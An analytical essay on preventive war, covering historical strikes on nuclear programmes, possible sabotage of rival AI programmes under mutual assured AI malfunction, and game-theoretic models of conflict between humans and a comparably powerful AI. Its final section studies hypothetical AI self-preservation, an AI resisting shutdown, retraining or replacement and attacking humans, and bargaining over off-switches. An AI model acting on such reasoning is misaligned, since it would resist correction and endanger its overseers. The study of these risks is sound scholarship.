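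Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, looked for the pattern across pairs of states. They could not survey past leaders about their expectations, so they used a statistical model's forecasts of each state's future power instead. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it, as Fearon's model predicts. The forecasts may differ from what leaders believed at the time, and Levy warns that the usual data on armies, economies and populations miss sudden changes such as a finished railway, an arms sale or a new weapon.

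*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two had fought before, when a highly autocratic government ran the programme, and when their foreign policies diverged. The coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006), which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data.

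Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of condemnation seemed to deter states. In Fuhrmann's own case histories, however, governments held back for both reasons. The discrepancy may be partly because the data set includes plans as well as attacks. A government that prepared a strike and then dropped it for fear of retaliation or condemnation still counts as having been interested in striking, so these fears may appear to matter less than they did in the final decision.

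In the best-known count, Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. That share depends on which rivalries are included. Adding ten peaceful ones would lower it from 75% to 46%. Xinru Ma and David Kang object more broadly that research on power transitions draws nearly all its cases from Europe since the 1820s, and that this has led scholars to expect too much war.

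Allison's total also doesn't show who attacked or why. He includes Japan and the United States in 1941, with Japan as the rising power, though Japan had not caught up with the United States when it attacked. Copeland thinks Japan's leaders attacked because trade restrictions were cutting the country off from resources and they expected it to decline.

### Why governments held back

The military consequences of attacking seem to have mattered most when the target could start a large war. President Kennedy considered using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's nuclear plants, and in 1994 the Clinton administration was prepared to risk war over North Korea's. Fuhrmann reports that the United States refrained both times partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. China and North Korea both later built nuclear weapons. Bismarck compared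 preventive war to suicide for fear of death, and his objection is strong for a government that can survive its rival's rise.

A government may also **doubt that a strike would work**, as Harmon's committee did in 1949. Even a successful raid may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. According to Scott Silverstone, when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, British and French leaders feared that even a victorious preventive war would leave an unstable and illegitimate peace. Many people have since thought those leaders were wrong, but they had to decide without knowing what Hitler would do.

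**Moral and domestic limits** are harder to measure, because leaders like to give honourable reasons for decisions made on other grounds. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Officials in New Delhi feared international condemnation. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought Americans would support drastic action only out of great anger or great fright, and that a rival's new weapon would not frighten them enough. Levy adds that a leader who starts a war takes the political blame for it, while one who waits can leave the consequences to a successor. He also cites psychological research that suggests a reason to strike, since people who expect to lose often gamble to avoid the loss.

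The hope of accommodation kept Britain and the United States at peace as American power overtook British power around 1900. Britain gave way on the Venezuelan border and on control of a canal through Panama, and each concession was small enough for Britain to accept. A deal with North Korea temporarily ended the crisis of 1994. Accommodation also depends on what the declining side thinks its rival wants. When Egypt arranged to buy Czech arms in 1955, Israeli leaders believed that another war was inevitable and could not get comparable weapons from France or the United States. Israel attacked the following year.

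### When the shift takes months

Several of these restraints take time to work. Britain had decades to adjust to American power, and a declining state with years to respond can rearm or look for allies. Levy points out that a rapid shift takes those options away. He thinks leaders may also treat the speed of the shift as a sign of how far the rival will eventually pull ahead, so a fast start could frighten them even if growth soon levelled off.

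A shift completed within eighteen months would also change the politics. A leader who chose to wait would probably still be in office to face the consequences, and could not leave them to a successor. Brodie's doubt that the public would take fright might hold for longer, since voters would have little time to grasp what was happening. But a government could order a cyberattack or a single raid without asking them.

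Delay is also worth more when capability grows fast. Six months gains little against a state that can resume enriching uranium whenever it likes. In a race where capability doubles every four months, a side that halted its rival for six months and kept growing itself would gain one and a half doublings, or a factor of about 2.8. If capability doubled every twelve days, it would gain fifteen doublings, a factor of more than 30,000. Modest results like those in Iran could then look worthwhile. The calculation assumes that retaliation does not stop the attacker's own programme and that the rival cannot restart from a hidden copy. Israel had little reason to worry about either in 1981 or 2007, because each target was one large building and its owner had no nuclear weapons.

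Governments would make similar intelligence errors during a rapid AI shift, with even less time to correct them. American analysts were off by about four years on the date of the Soviet bomb, and German leaders misjudged Russian growth over a similar span. In a shift lasting months, an error of a few weeks could lead a government to attack over a threat that did not exist or to miss a real one.

The precedents are weakest for rivals that can already destroy each other. States have bombed nuclear programmes before the target had a weapon, but Fuhrmann records only one attack on the nuclear plant of a state that already had the bomb. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. In 1969 the Soviet Union backed away from attacking China, which had very few nuclear weapons. That is some reason to expect caution between nuclear powers, although Moscow could wait because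 it was going to remain far stronger than China for years.

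## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

The United States and China lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by one on the other's AI programme would have almost no precedent. Researchers who study whether it could happen rely on political judgement, simple game-theory models and role-played crises. These methods can help show what a government would have to believe before it attacked, and whether a threat of sabotage could keep the peace, but they can't produce a trustworthy probability of an attack.

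### What would tempt a government to attack

Burdette and Demelash base their analysis on four variables, which Clark quotes in his newsletter: the shift of power a government expects, how well each method of attack would work, what the government would lose by using each, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict here includes both war and the demands a stronger rival might make.

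Fearon's condition for preventive war has no term for how well an attack works, because he assumed that war settles the dispute for good. An attack on an AI programme may settle very little. Suppose that waiting carries a probability q of a loss L, that an attack would prevent the loss with probability e, and that the attack costs C on average, including any retaliation. Attacking is then better than waiting when

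**e × q × L > C**

These terms could explain why Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The invented figures below illustrate one possible reason, counting total subjection to a rival as a loss of 100.

| | Preventing a rival's monopoly | Preserving one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that waiting leads to the loss (q) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
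| Size of the loss (L) | 100 | 40 |
| Chance that an attack prevents it (e) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| What the attack saves on average | 9 | 19.2 |

If attacking lowers a state's payoff by 15, only the state with the monopoly attacks. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast about technology nobody has built yet. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and could use it to find and sabotage a rival's project. But it also has less to lose, since a rival that catches up becomes its equal rather than its master. That could reverse the result. If the end of the monopoly counted as a loss of only 20, attacking would save 9.6, which is less than 15, so the state would not attack.

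In their 2025 working paper, Burdette and Demelash compared how likely the two motives were to cause preventive *war*. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion but compares preventive *attacks*, and still judges war unlikely in absolute terms. The change matters because a government can attack an AI programme without starting a war, for instance by corrupting a rival's training run and denying it, so sabotage could be fairly common even if war is unlikely.

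According to a passage that Clark quotes from the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for getting there first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that has fallen behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to fight.

Before attacking, a leader would have to believe four things: that the shift in power will be decisive and irreversible, that the enemy intends to destroy the country, that force can prevent this, and that a general war will not follow. If the leader had a 50% chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, the chance of holding all four would be about 6%. But the beliefs are surely not independent, because a leader convinced of the first two has a strong motive to believe the others. The combined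 chance could therefore be well above 6%, and it could rise quickly after one alarming intelligence report.

### Attacking a nuclear power

Rendall and colleagues give reasons for and against expecting an attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency could lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of an AI, but it also makes preventive war less likely. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Missiles could hit its data centres, but the rival would be a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an "ostensibly harmless activity". A project to build superintelligence might look from outside like a company running computers.

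Their main reason for thinking a state might still attack is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government might run a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AIs were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

The comparison with Cuba is weaker in two respects. President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites, whereas a government worried about a rival's AI programme might have only a spy's account of how fast the research was going. Kennedy could also demand that the Soviet Union ship its missiles home, and the United States could check that it had. A rival told to give up what it had learned about AI could agree, hand over some computers and keep a copy of the research. A crisis over AI might therefore be harder both to start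 and to end than the one over Cuba.

A war that started over something else might also spread to the AI programmes. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. Once war began, C in the inequality above would fall sharply, because a government already fighting its rival would have already suffered much of the political and military harm that attacking data centres would bring. It might then attack them even if it would never have started a war over them.

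*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against racing to build superintelligence partly because a race could provoke an attack. It points out that people who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally. If those assumptions are true, China has a reason to stop an American project by force before it succeeds. The paper also argues that a race would make loss of control more likely and would undermine liberal democracy.

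An advocate of racing could reply that China does not take superintelligence that seriously, and Delaney's reading of Chinese opinion gives this some support. But that would also remove much of the reason for hurrying, because a government that does not take superintelligence seriously is unlikely to be racing to build it. Rendall and colleagues say China doesn't yet appear bent on getting there first. The danger that Katzke and Futerman describe would be greatest if China changed its mind late, when the American project was already far ahead.

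Burdette and Demelash disagree with Katzke and Futerman less than their conclusions suggest. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* examines what governments would do *if* they believed that superintelligence would be decisive, whereas Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely also has to account for how likely governments are to believe this. If enough leaders became convinced, the two conclusions could converge even without a new weapon.

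### A threat of sabotage as a deterrent

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to keep a stable peace through the threat of such attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI before it is finished, and that governments that know this in advance have little reason to begin one.

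AI programmes give a rival two reasons to attack. A programme may succeed and let its owner dictate terms, or its owner may lose control of the AI, which could threaten everyone. The second reason doesn't fit the bargaining models, where the declining side fears how the rising side will use its strength. A government may be quite sure of its rival's good intentions and still doubt its competence. A treaty barring the rival from exploiting its lead would not address that doubt, even if the rival was certain to comply.

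The methods of sabotage form a ladder of increasing severity.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones, spying on sites |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, degrading its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disrupting a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Destroying a data centre or its power plant |
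| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because an AI project is easy to disrupt from within. Training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so an attacker could introduce faults that look like bad luck. They recommend that governments get better at sabotaging AI projects through cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles.

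*Superintelligence Strategy* presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) partly as a description of the present. It calls MAIM the "default regime", meaning that great powers are already vulnerable to each other's sabotage whether or not they have signed anything. A state must expect to lose its project if *any* rival considers it an unacceptable risk, so the danger grows with the number of rivals. If three governments each had an independent 20% chance of reaching that conclusion, the chance that at least one would reach it is about 49%.

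*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a standoff, in which states deter each other by threatening to attack AI projects, is better than the alternatives it considers. It argues that a voluntary pause would fail because nobody could verify it and armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. In the paper's view, a secret American crash programme would also fail, because satellites would easily find the site and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The standoff is meant to be temporary. States that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept inspections, since a project that others can inspect is less likely to be attacked.

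### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

A government practising nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike a country that has not attacked anyone. The threatened strike is therefore a preventive attack by the definitions used here. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) likewise describes MAIM as an analogue of nuclear deterrence that operates through "preventive sabotage".

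A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in one way more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Once a country has lost its cities, destroying the enemy's cities does it little good, and strategists have long worried that the enemy might count on this. Sabotage benefits the state that carries it out, because it stops or delays what that state fears. But timing matters far more for sabotage. Nuclear retaliation can come hours or days after the attack, whereas sabotage may be useless once the rival has succeeded.

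Sabotage also has to be much more reliable than nuclear retaliation, because it hurts less. Suppose a government values the success of its AI project at V, would lose K if a rival sabotaged it, and counts giving up the project as 0. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the threat deters the government when

**s > V/(V + K)**

Suppose V is 10. If the government would lose only some money and a year's work to sabotage, K might be 1, and the threat would deter it only when s is above 91%. If the punishment were nuclear devastation, with K at 990, a 1% chance would be enough. Nuclear deterrence can therefore tolerate far more doubt than MAIM can about whether the threat would be carried out.

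A rival stops the project only if it notices in time, decides to attack and then does enough damage. If each of these has a 90% chance given the ones before it, s is 73%, well below the 91% threshold. The threshold is even higher if giving up the project means that somebody else wins the race. When a rival's victory would hurt a state as much as sabotage, even certain sabotage would not deter it. MAIM can restrain one serious contender only if it restrains all the others at about the same time.

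Crisis stability is another difficulty. Under nuclear deterrence, each side's weapons are safe and its cities are exposed. Under MAIM, the exposed target is the AI project, which is itself a source of power. A state that disabled its rival's project while its own continued would gain an advantage, so each has some reason to go first, as in Schelling's gunfight. The victim's ability to sabotage the attacker's project in return is a good reason not to attack. This deterrent lasts as long as states rely on missiles and human hackers for sabotage. If a state's best means of sabotage is the AI it is developing, a successful first attack also removes much of the victim's ability to retaliate.

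### Objections to MAIM

Criticism of MAIM began within weeks. In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work. The same month, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, examined what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. The objections mostly concern some part of s, the chance that sabotage stops the project.

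#### Seeing the project in time

Satellite images can show buildings and power lines, but not a better training method or a system that a company has not yet released.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is easy, and that for most of them an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough. That may be true of companies with ordinary security, but a government that took over a project because it feared sabotage would presumably ban staff phones first. As AIs took over more of the research, there would also be fewer human conversations to intercept.

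Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of its rival's sites. This access would resemble the unarmed flights that the Open Skies Treaty allowed over each member's territory. An AI could examine code and commands on the spot and report only whether the site was complying. Human inspectors couldn't do this so easily, because they would remember the secrets they had seen. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the idea is speculative. Each side would also need to trust an AI inspector that the other side had a strong incentive to deceive.

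Better information matters a lot because dangerous AI projects are rare. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance, and foreign analysts flag 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. On average, they would flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless, so a government that attacked every flagged project would usually hit the wrong target. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects flagged to 1%, only about one in six flagged projects would be harmless.

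#### Drawing the red line

A state that threatens sabotage also has to make clear what it forbids. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tolerate everyday AI services and sabotage only "destabilizing" projects, but the same chips can be used to run those services and to improve the next model. They also distinguish two advantages a project might bring. A state with **subnuclear dominance** could subdue others by means such as a devastating cyberweapon but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, while a state with a **strategic monopoly** would not. A rival has much more reason to attack in the second case, but it may not be able to tell in advance which advantage a project will bring, and the project's owner may not know either.

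Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states clarify the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the opening of a general war. An agreed ladder shows what a saboteur might do next, but it does not show what would make a rival take the first step, which a government planning an AI project also needs to know.

The automation of research shows how hard it is to fix the point at which a rival would act. Anthropic measures this automation as a percentage, which is rising. If full automation is intolerable, a rival would have to choose some percentage at which to act, and a project could approach it in steps, each too small to justify attacking a nuclear power. In the bargaining models, small steps keep the peace because the side under pressure never gains by fighting over the next one. Here they could let a state reach a decisive lead without provoking the sabotage meant to prevent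 it.

If the red line were early and simple, such as a limit on the size of a data centre, it would be easier to see when a state crossed it, and there would be more time to respond. But such a line would also forbid many projects that threaten nobody. Governments might doubt that anyone would risk a war over one of these projects, so the threat would deter them less.

#### How much delay an attack buys

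Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of them but leaves the supply of new ones untouched. The country recovers its original stock in about eleven months. It reaches ten times that stock only six weeks later than it would have without the attack, because nearly all the chips it has by then arrived after the attack. The faster a country is adding chips, the less an attack on its existing stock sets it back in the long run.

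If an attack on chip factories stopped deliveries for two years, the rival would reach each later chip total two years late. But it would not stop a project that already had the chips it needed. Such an attack is therefore most useful early, when there is little evidence that the rival's project is dangerous. By the time the evidence is strong, the attacker has to target the data centres instead. Since many countries depend on the same few factories, attacking them would also make enemies of states outside the dispute and could cut off the attacker's own supply.

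The victim can also adapt by reallocating its remaining chips. If its leading project had a fifth of the country's AI chips and the attack destroyed four-fifths of the total, the government could give the project all the remaining chips. The project would then have as many as before, and ordinary customers would bear the whole loss. The attack might even help the project if the government had previously been unwilling to take chips from private companies.

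Destroying a rival's chips leaves its knowledge and any copies of its models intact. Sabotage that corrupts a model without its owner noticing might do more lasting damage than explosives, provided no clean copy survives.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply to part of this by arguing that the most valuable sites cannot be hidden. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building a standard one and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively difficult. A rival could also sabotage the site during the years of construction, and burying it would not protect it from hackers or a bribed employee.

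This is a strong argument against burying facilities but a weaker one against dispersing them, because a company that spread its work over fifty ordinary buildings would not need to protect any of them very well. Whether a company can do this depends on how much training requires one huge cluster of chips, which may change. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI development may need less centralisation in the far future, and suggest that AI inspections could help then.

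Other researchers want governments to encourage that kind of dispersal. In a passage Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that a preventive attack would take more resources and achieve less. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree *not* to fortify, on the model of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. A government can't follow both recommendations. Hardening makes sense if a preventive attack is unlikely and would mostly result from temptation, because it removes the temptation. But if the greater danger is an unchecked bid for dominance, hardening protects the project that others most need to stop. It could also prompt a rival to attack a half-finished site because it saw this as its last chance.

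#### Escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the risk of a wider war partly through an escalation ladder and partly through where data centres are built. They argue that cyberattacks could cause severe disruption with minimal diplomatic fallout. States could also build large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos during the Cold War, so that an attack would be less likely to harm civilians.

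Secret sabotage may fail to deter, though, because a government that blames a failed training run on bad luck will simply try again. To deter, a saboteur has to let the victim know at least roughly what happened, and the victim may then retaliate. Engineers who can't explain a genuine failure may also wrongly suspect foreign sabotage. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation, because one side wouldn't know that the other had already compromised its systems.

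A state whose quiet sabotage failed would have to give up or escalate. Harsher attacks raise K in the inequality above, so a smaller chance of them is enough to deter. But a government is less likely to order them against a nuclear power, which lowers s. Threatening a missile strike doesn't solve the reliability problem if the other side thinks the threat is a bluff.

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims, using the example of an American project and a Chinese response. The first is that China will expect the project to leave it almost powerless. The second is that, if China expects this, it will sabotage the project. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70%. If, purely for illustration, each of the other two has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance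 that all three are true is about 18%.

- China does not feel mortally threatened, or feels threatened but does nothing: 65%.
- China acts and the United States backs down: 17.5%.
- China acts and the United States carries on regardless: 17.5%.

MAIM works as intended only in the second case. In the third, the two countries attack each other's most valuable industry and neither has a reason to stop. Anyone relying on MAIM to keep the peace needs the third claim to be very probable, but there is less evidence about it than about the others, because it depends on how a particular American president would react to an attack on American soil.

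### What the games show

Simple games can test whether an argument is consistent, but their results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical countries that simultaneously decide whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first and benefits more than the other, but AGI from an accelerated programme is riskier.

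In a simplified version with invented numbers, the winner gets 10 and the loser 2. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of winning, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. If the winner accelerated, both countries lose R.

| R | Each country's payoff if neither accelerates | If both do | If only one does (that one / the other) | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
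| 2 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 / 2.5 | Both accelerate |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 / 1 | Each does what it expects of the other |
| 9 | 6 | −3 | 1.25 / −2.75 | Neither accelerates |

The first row is a **prisoner's dilemma**. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. In the second row, a country should be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful too, and in this example it only needs to think its rival's care is a little more likely than not. Katzke and Futerman call this second kind of game a **trust dilemma**, and they think the race for superintelligence is one. The rows differ only in how much danger the two governments see in hasty AGI.

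Abraham and colleagues reach a broadly similar result. When the reward for being first exceeds the perceived risks, countries tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The countries in their study cannot attack each other, so it bears on why a race might start but offers no direct evidence on whether it would end in a strike.

Root does let the players attack. His first game is another prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. He then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each addition makes matters worse.

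The finding about repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate. A player who cheats can expect to be punished in later rounds. That threat may fail when one breakthrough could end the contest, since the loser might never be able to retaliate.

Root's players sabotage each other, but his game doesn't test MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the *threat* of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary, and players who each move once, at the same time, cannot threaten each other. A game could support their view only if it had at least two stages, in which one side decides whether to begin a project and the other then decides whether to attack it. The result would depend, as before, on whether the second player can see what the first has done and whether attacking would then leave it better off.

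### What people recommend in exercises

RAND has also run a series of "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to an imagined crisis involving the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on these exercises, which used a scenario called Two Moonshots.

The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is what one would expect from Burdette and Demelash's variables. The evidence comes from people reacting to a scenario, whereas a game theorist has to assume how they would react.

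These were recommendations by participants who did not have to live with the consequences. Someone who urges a bold response in an exercise is not predicting that a president would order it, and "more aggressive" does not necessarily mean an attack. The exercise is better evidence of how an argument inside a government might go. Officials looking at the same events could split over how they define a word, and those with the most alarming definition would also be the ones asking to skip the meetings where somebody might challenge it.

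## Would humans and an AI of comparable power attack each other?

A government that strikes a rival's data centres fears what other people would do with AI, but an AI with its own aims could also be a rival. Humans would then be the declining side, because the AI's abilities could grow much faster than theirs. No such conflict has happened, so the arguments about it rest on bargaining models, games with invented payoffs and speculation.

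*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein 2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to AIs with three features: their goals conflict with people's, they can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and they have roughly human-level power. Goldstein expects conflicting goals partly because an AI's goals come from training, which can produce goals its designers did not want. Another reason is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, which people also want.

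In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein write that today's AIs lack the third feature. They call these AIs low-power systems, which humans can reliably control.

### Three causes of war

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so most disputes end without war. Goldstein considers three reasons bargaining can fail and thinks each would be unusually strong between humans and AIs.

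The two sides might misjudge each other's strength. A score on an AI test does not measure the chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over computer networks instead of land, biological weapons would not harm software, and neither side would have an earlier war of this kind to learn from. Uncertainty alone would not prevent a deal, since both sides could be equally unsure and settle on even odds, but disagreement about the odds could. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If humans think they have an 80% chance of winning, they will not accept less than 64% of the prize. If the AI thinks it has a 60% chance, it will not accept less than 48%. These demands add up to 112% of the prize, so no division satisfies both.

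Goldstein expects such disagreements because AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, and both have a reason to bluff. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI could resist at all. Someone certain of a human victory would offer the AI no more than a fifth of the prize. But current AIs learn largely from human writing, so their judgements may be closer to people's than Goldstein supposes.

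Goldstein's second cause is a **power shift**. More data and computing power have improved AI steadily, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AIs that improve AI could speed up progress. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, as in Fearon's model.

A lack of focal points is more likely to make a war worse than to start one. A focal point is a choice that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to make it. Schelling argued that focal points help enemies limit a war, for example by stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's game, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

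Human enemies often have the same kinds of things to protect, such as cities or civilians. AIs may have neither, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating symmetry by publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster, or by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. But AIs could also use a territory as a base, and elsewhere in the paper he looks for ways to make it harder for them to act together against humans.

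### Self-improvement and off-switches

Humans and an AI might try to prevent the power shift by agreement. The AI could promise not to improve itself, or it could accept an off-switch. Goldstein points out that such a bargain would itself change who is likely to win a later conflict.

Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. It will not accept less than 0.32 of the prize. If it accepts an off-switch that cuts its chance to 5%, humans can later push its share down to 0.04. They may promise to keep giving it 0.32, but nothing would make them do so. A right to self-improvement creates the same problem for humans. If the AI's chance rose from 40% to 80%, the share humans could insist on would fall from 0.48 to 0.16, and they would have to rely on the AI's promise for anything more.

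Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement allows a limited power shift. This may be too pessimistic, since Fearon's work on territory suggests that small concessions can keep the peace if the odds of winning change smoothly. Humans could allow one small upgrade at a time, test the AI after each, and get something in return. This would fail if a small upgrade produced a large jump in ability. An off-switch is harder to divide into steps because it either works or it doesn't. The two sides could still agree on one that covered only some copies of the AI.

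### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans. Models of strategic conflict do not apply to people who step on ant-hills, he writes, because the cost of fighting shrinks as the gap in power grows. In the bargaining model, an AI with a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.1% of the prize would still prefer some deals to war, but those deals would leave humans only about 0.1% to 0.2% of the prize. Humans might not survive on that share, and a small miscalculation could remove the AI's reason to offer it.

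The period of comparable power might also be short. Suppose it lasts from when an AI has a tenth of humanity's power until it has ten times humanity's power. That is a hundredfold increase, or six to seven doublings. If the AI's power doubled every four months, the period would last a little over two years. If it doubled every twelve days, the period would last less than three months, which is very little time to negotiate and test an agreement. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs of roughly comparable power to dominate the short and medium term, and most of their argument depends on this.

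### Why both sides attack

In Salib and Goldstein's game, humans and an AI each choose between attacking the other and ignoring it. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side does not. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, though both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. In Schelling's gunfight, two men who trusted each other could put their guns away, but trust does not help here because each side gains most by attacking an opponent that would not have attacked.

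Switching off, retraining or completely controlling an AI would all count as a human "attack" in this game, and software companies routinely replace old products. Salib and Goldstein compare an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% with a possible replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The company that owns the first AI has a strong reason to switch, and the law lets it do what it likes with its property. If the first AI resisted, police and governments would probably help the company. The company would get most of the benefit of the replacement, while everyone would share the risk that the AI fought back.

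Threatening the AI with punishment would not deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the law has to give it something to lose.

The result depends on Salib and Goldstein's assumption that successful conquest is worth more than peace. If conquering the other side were worth only 2,500, each side would prefer peace and would attack only if it thought the other side was more than one-third likely to attack. They acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest kind to resolve. Their analysis shows that law could matter even in a very bad case, but it gives no evidence about how likely that case is.

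### What legal rights could change

Salib and Goldstein first consider giving the AI a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. If the AI obeyed, it would get 1,500 and humans would get 3,500. This is enough to keep the peace, because the AI would get only 1,000 if it attacked instead, and humans would get only 3,000 if they left it alone.

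This arrangement is fragile. It lasts only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If exploiting the AI without restraint were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. Humans would also be constantly tempted to withdraw a right that reduced their own payoff, and the AI would know it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce many small contracts. For example, humans might give an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. Each side gets 3 from such an exchange and can then make another. After 1,667 exchanges, each has more than 5,000, so both do better by trading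 than by conquest.

This calculation does not discount later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed, but in their model a small discount is enough to reverse the result. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, so conquest, at 5,000, remains better. For trade to be better, the loss per exchange has to stay below 0.06%, which allows a discount of about 20% a year with one exchange a day, but only about 3% with one a week. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as discounting, so an AI that expected its owner to replace it soon would have little reason to value long-term trade. Gains that grew with each exchange would have the opposite effect.

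Both sides can end up fighting even if trade is worth more than conquest. Suppose a series of exchanges is worth 6,000 to each side. A side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If the series is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein think passing a law would help by showing the AI what humans intended to do.

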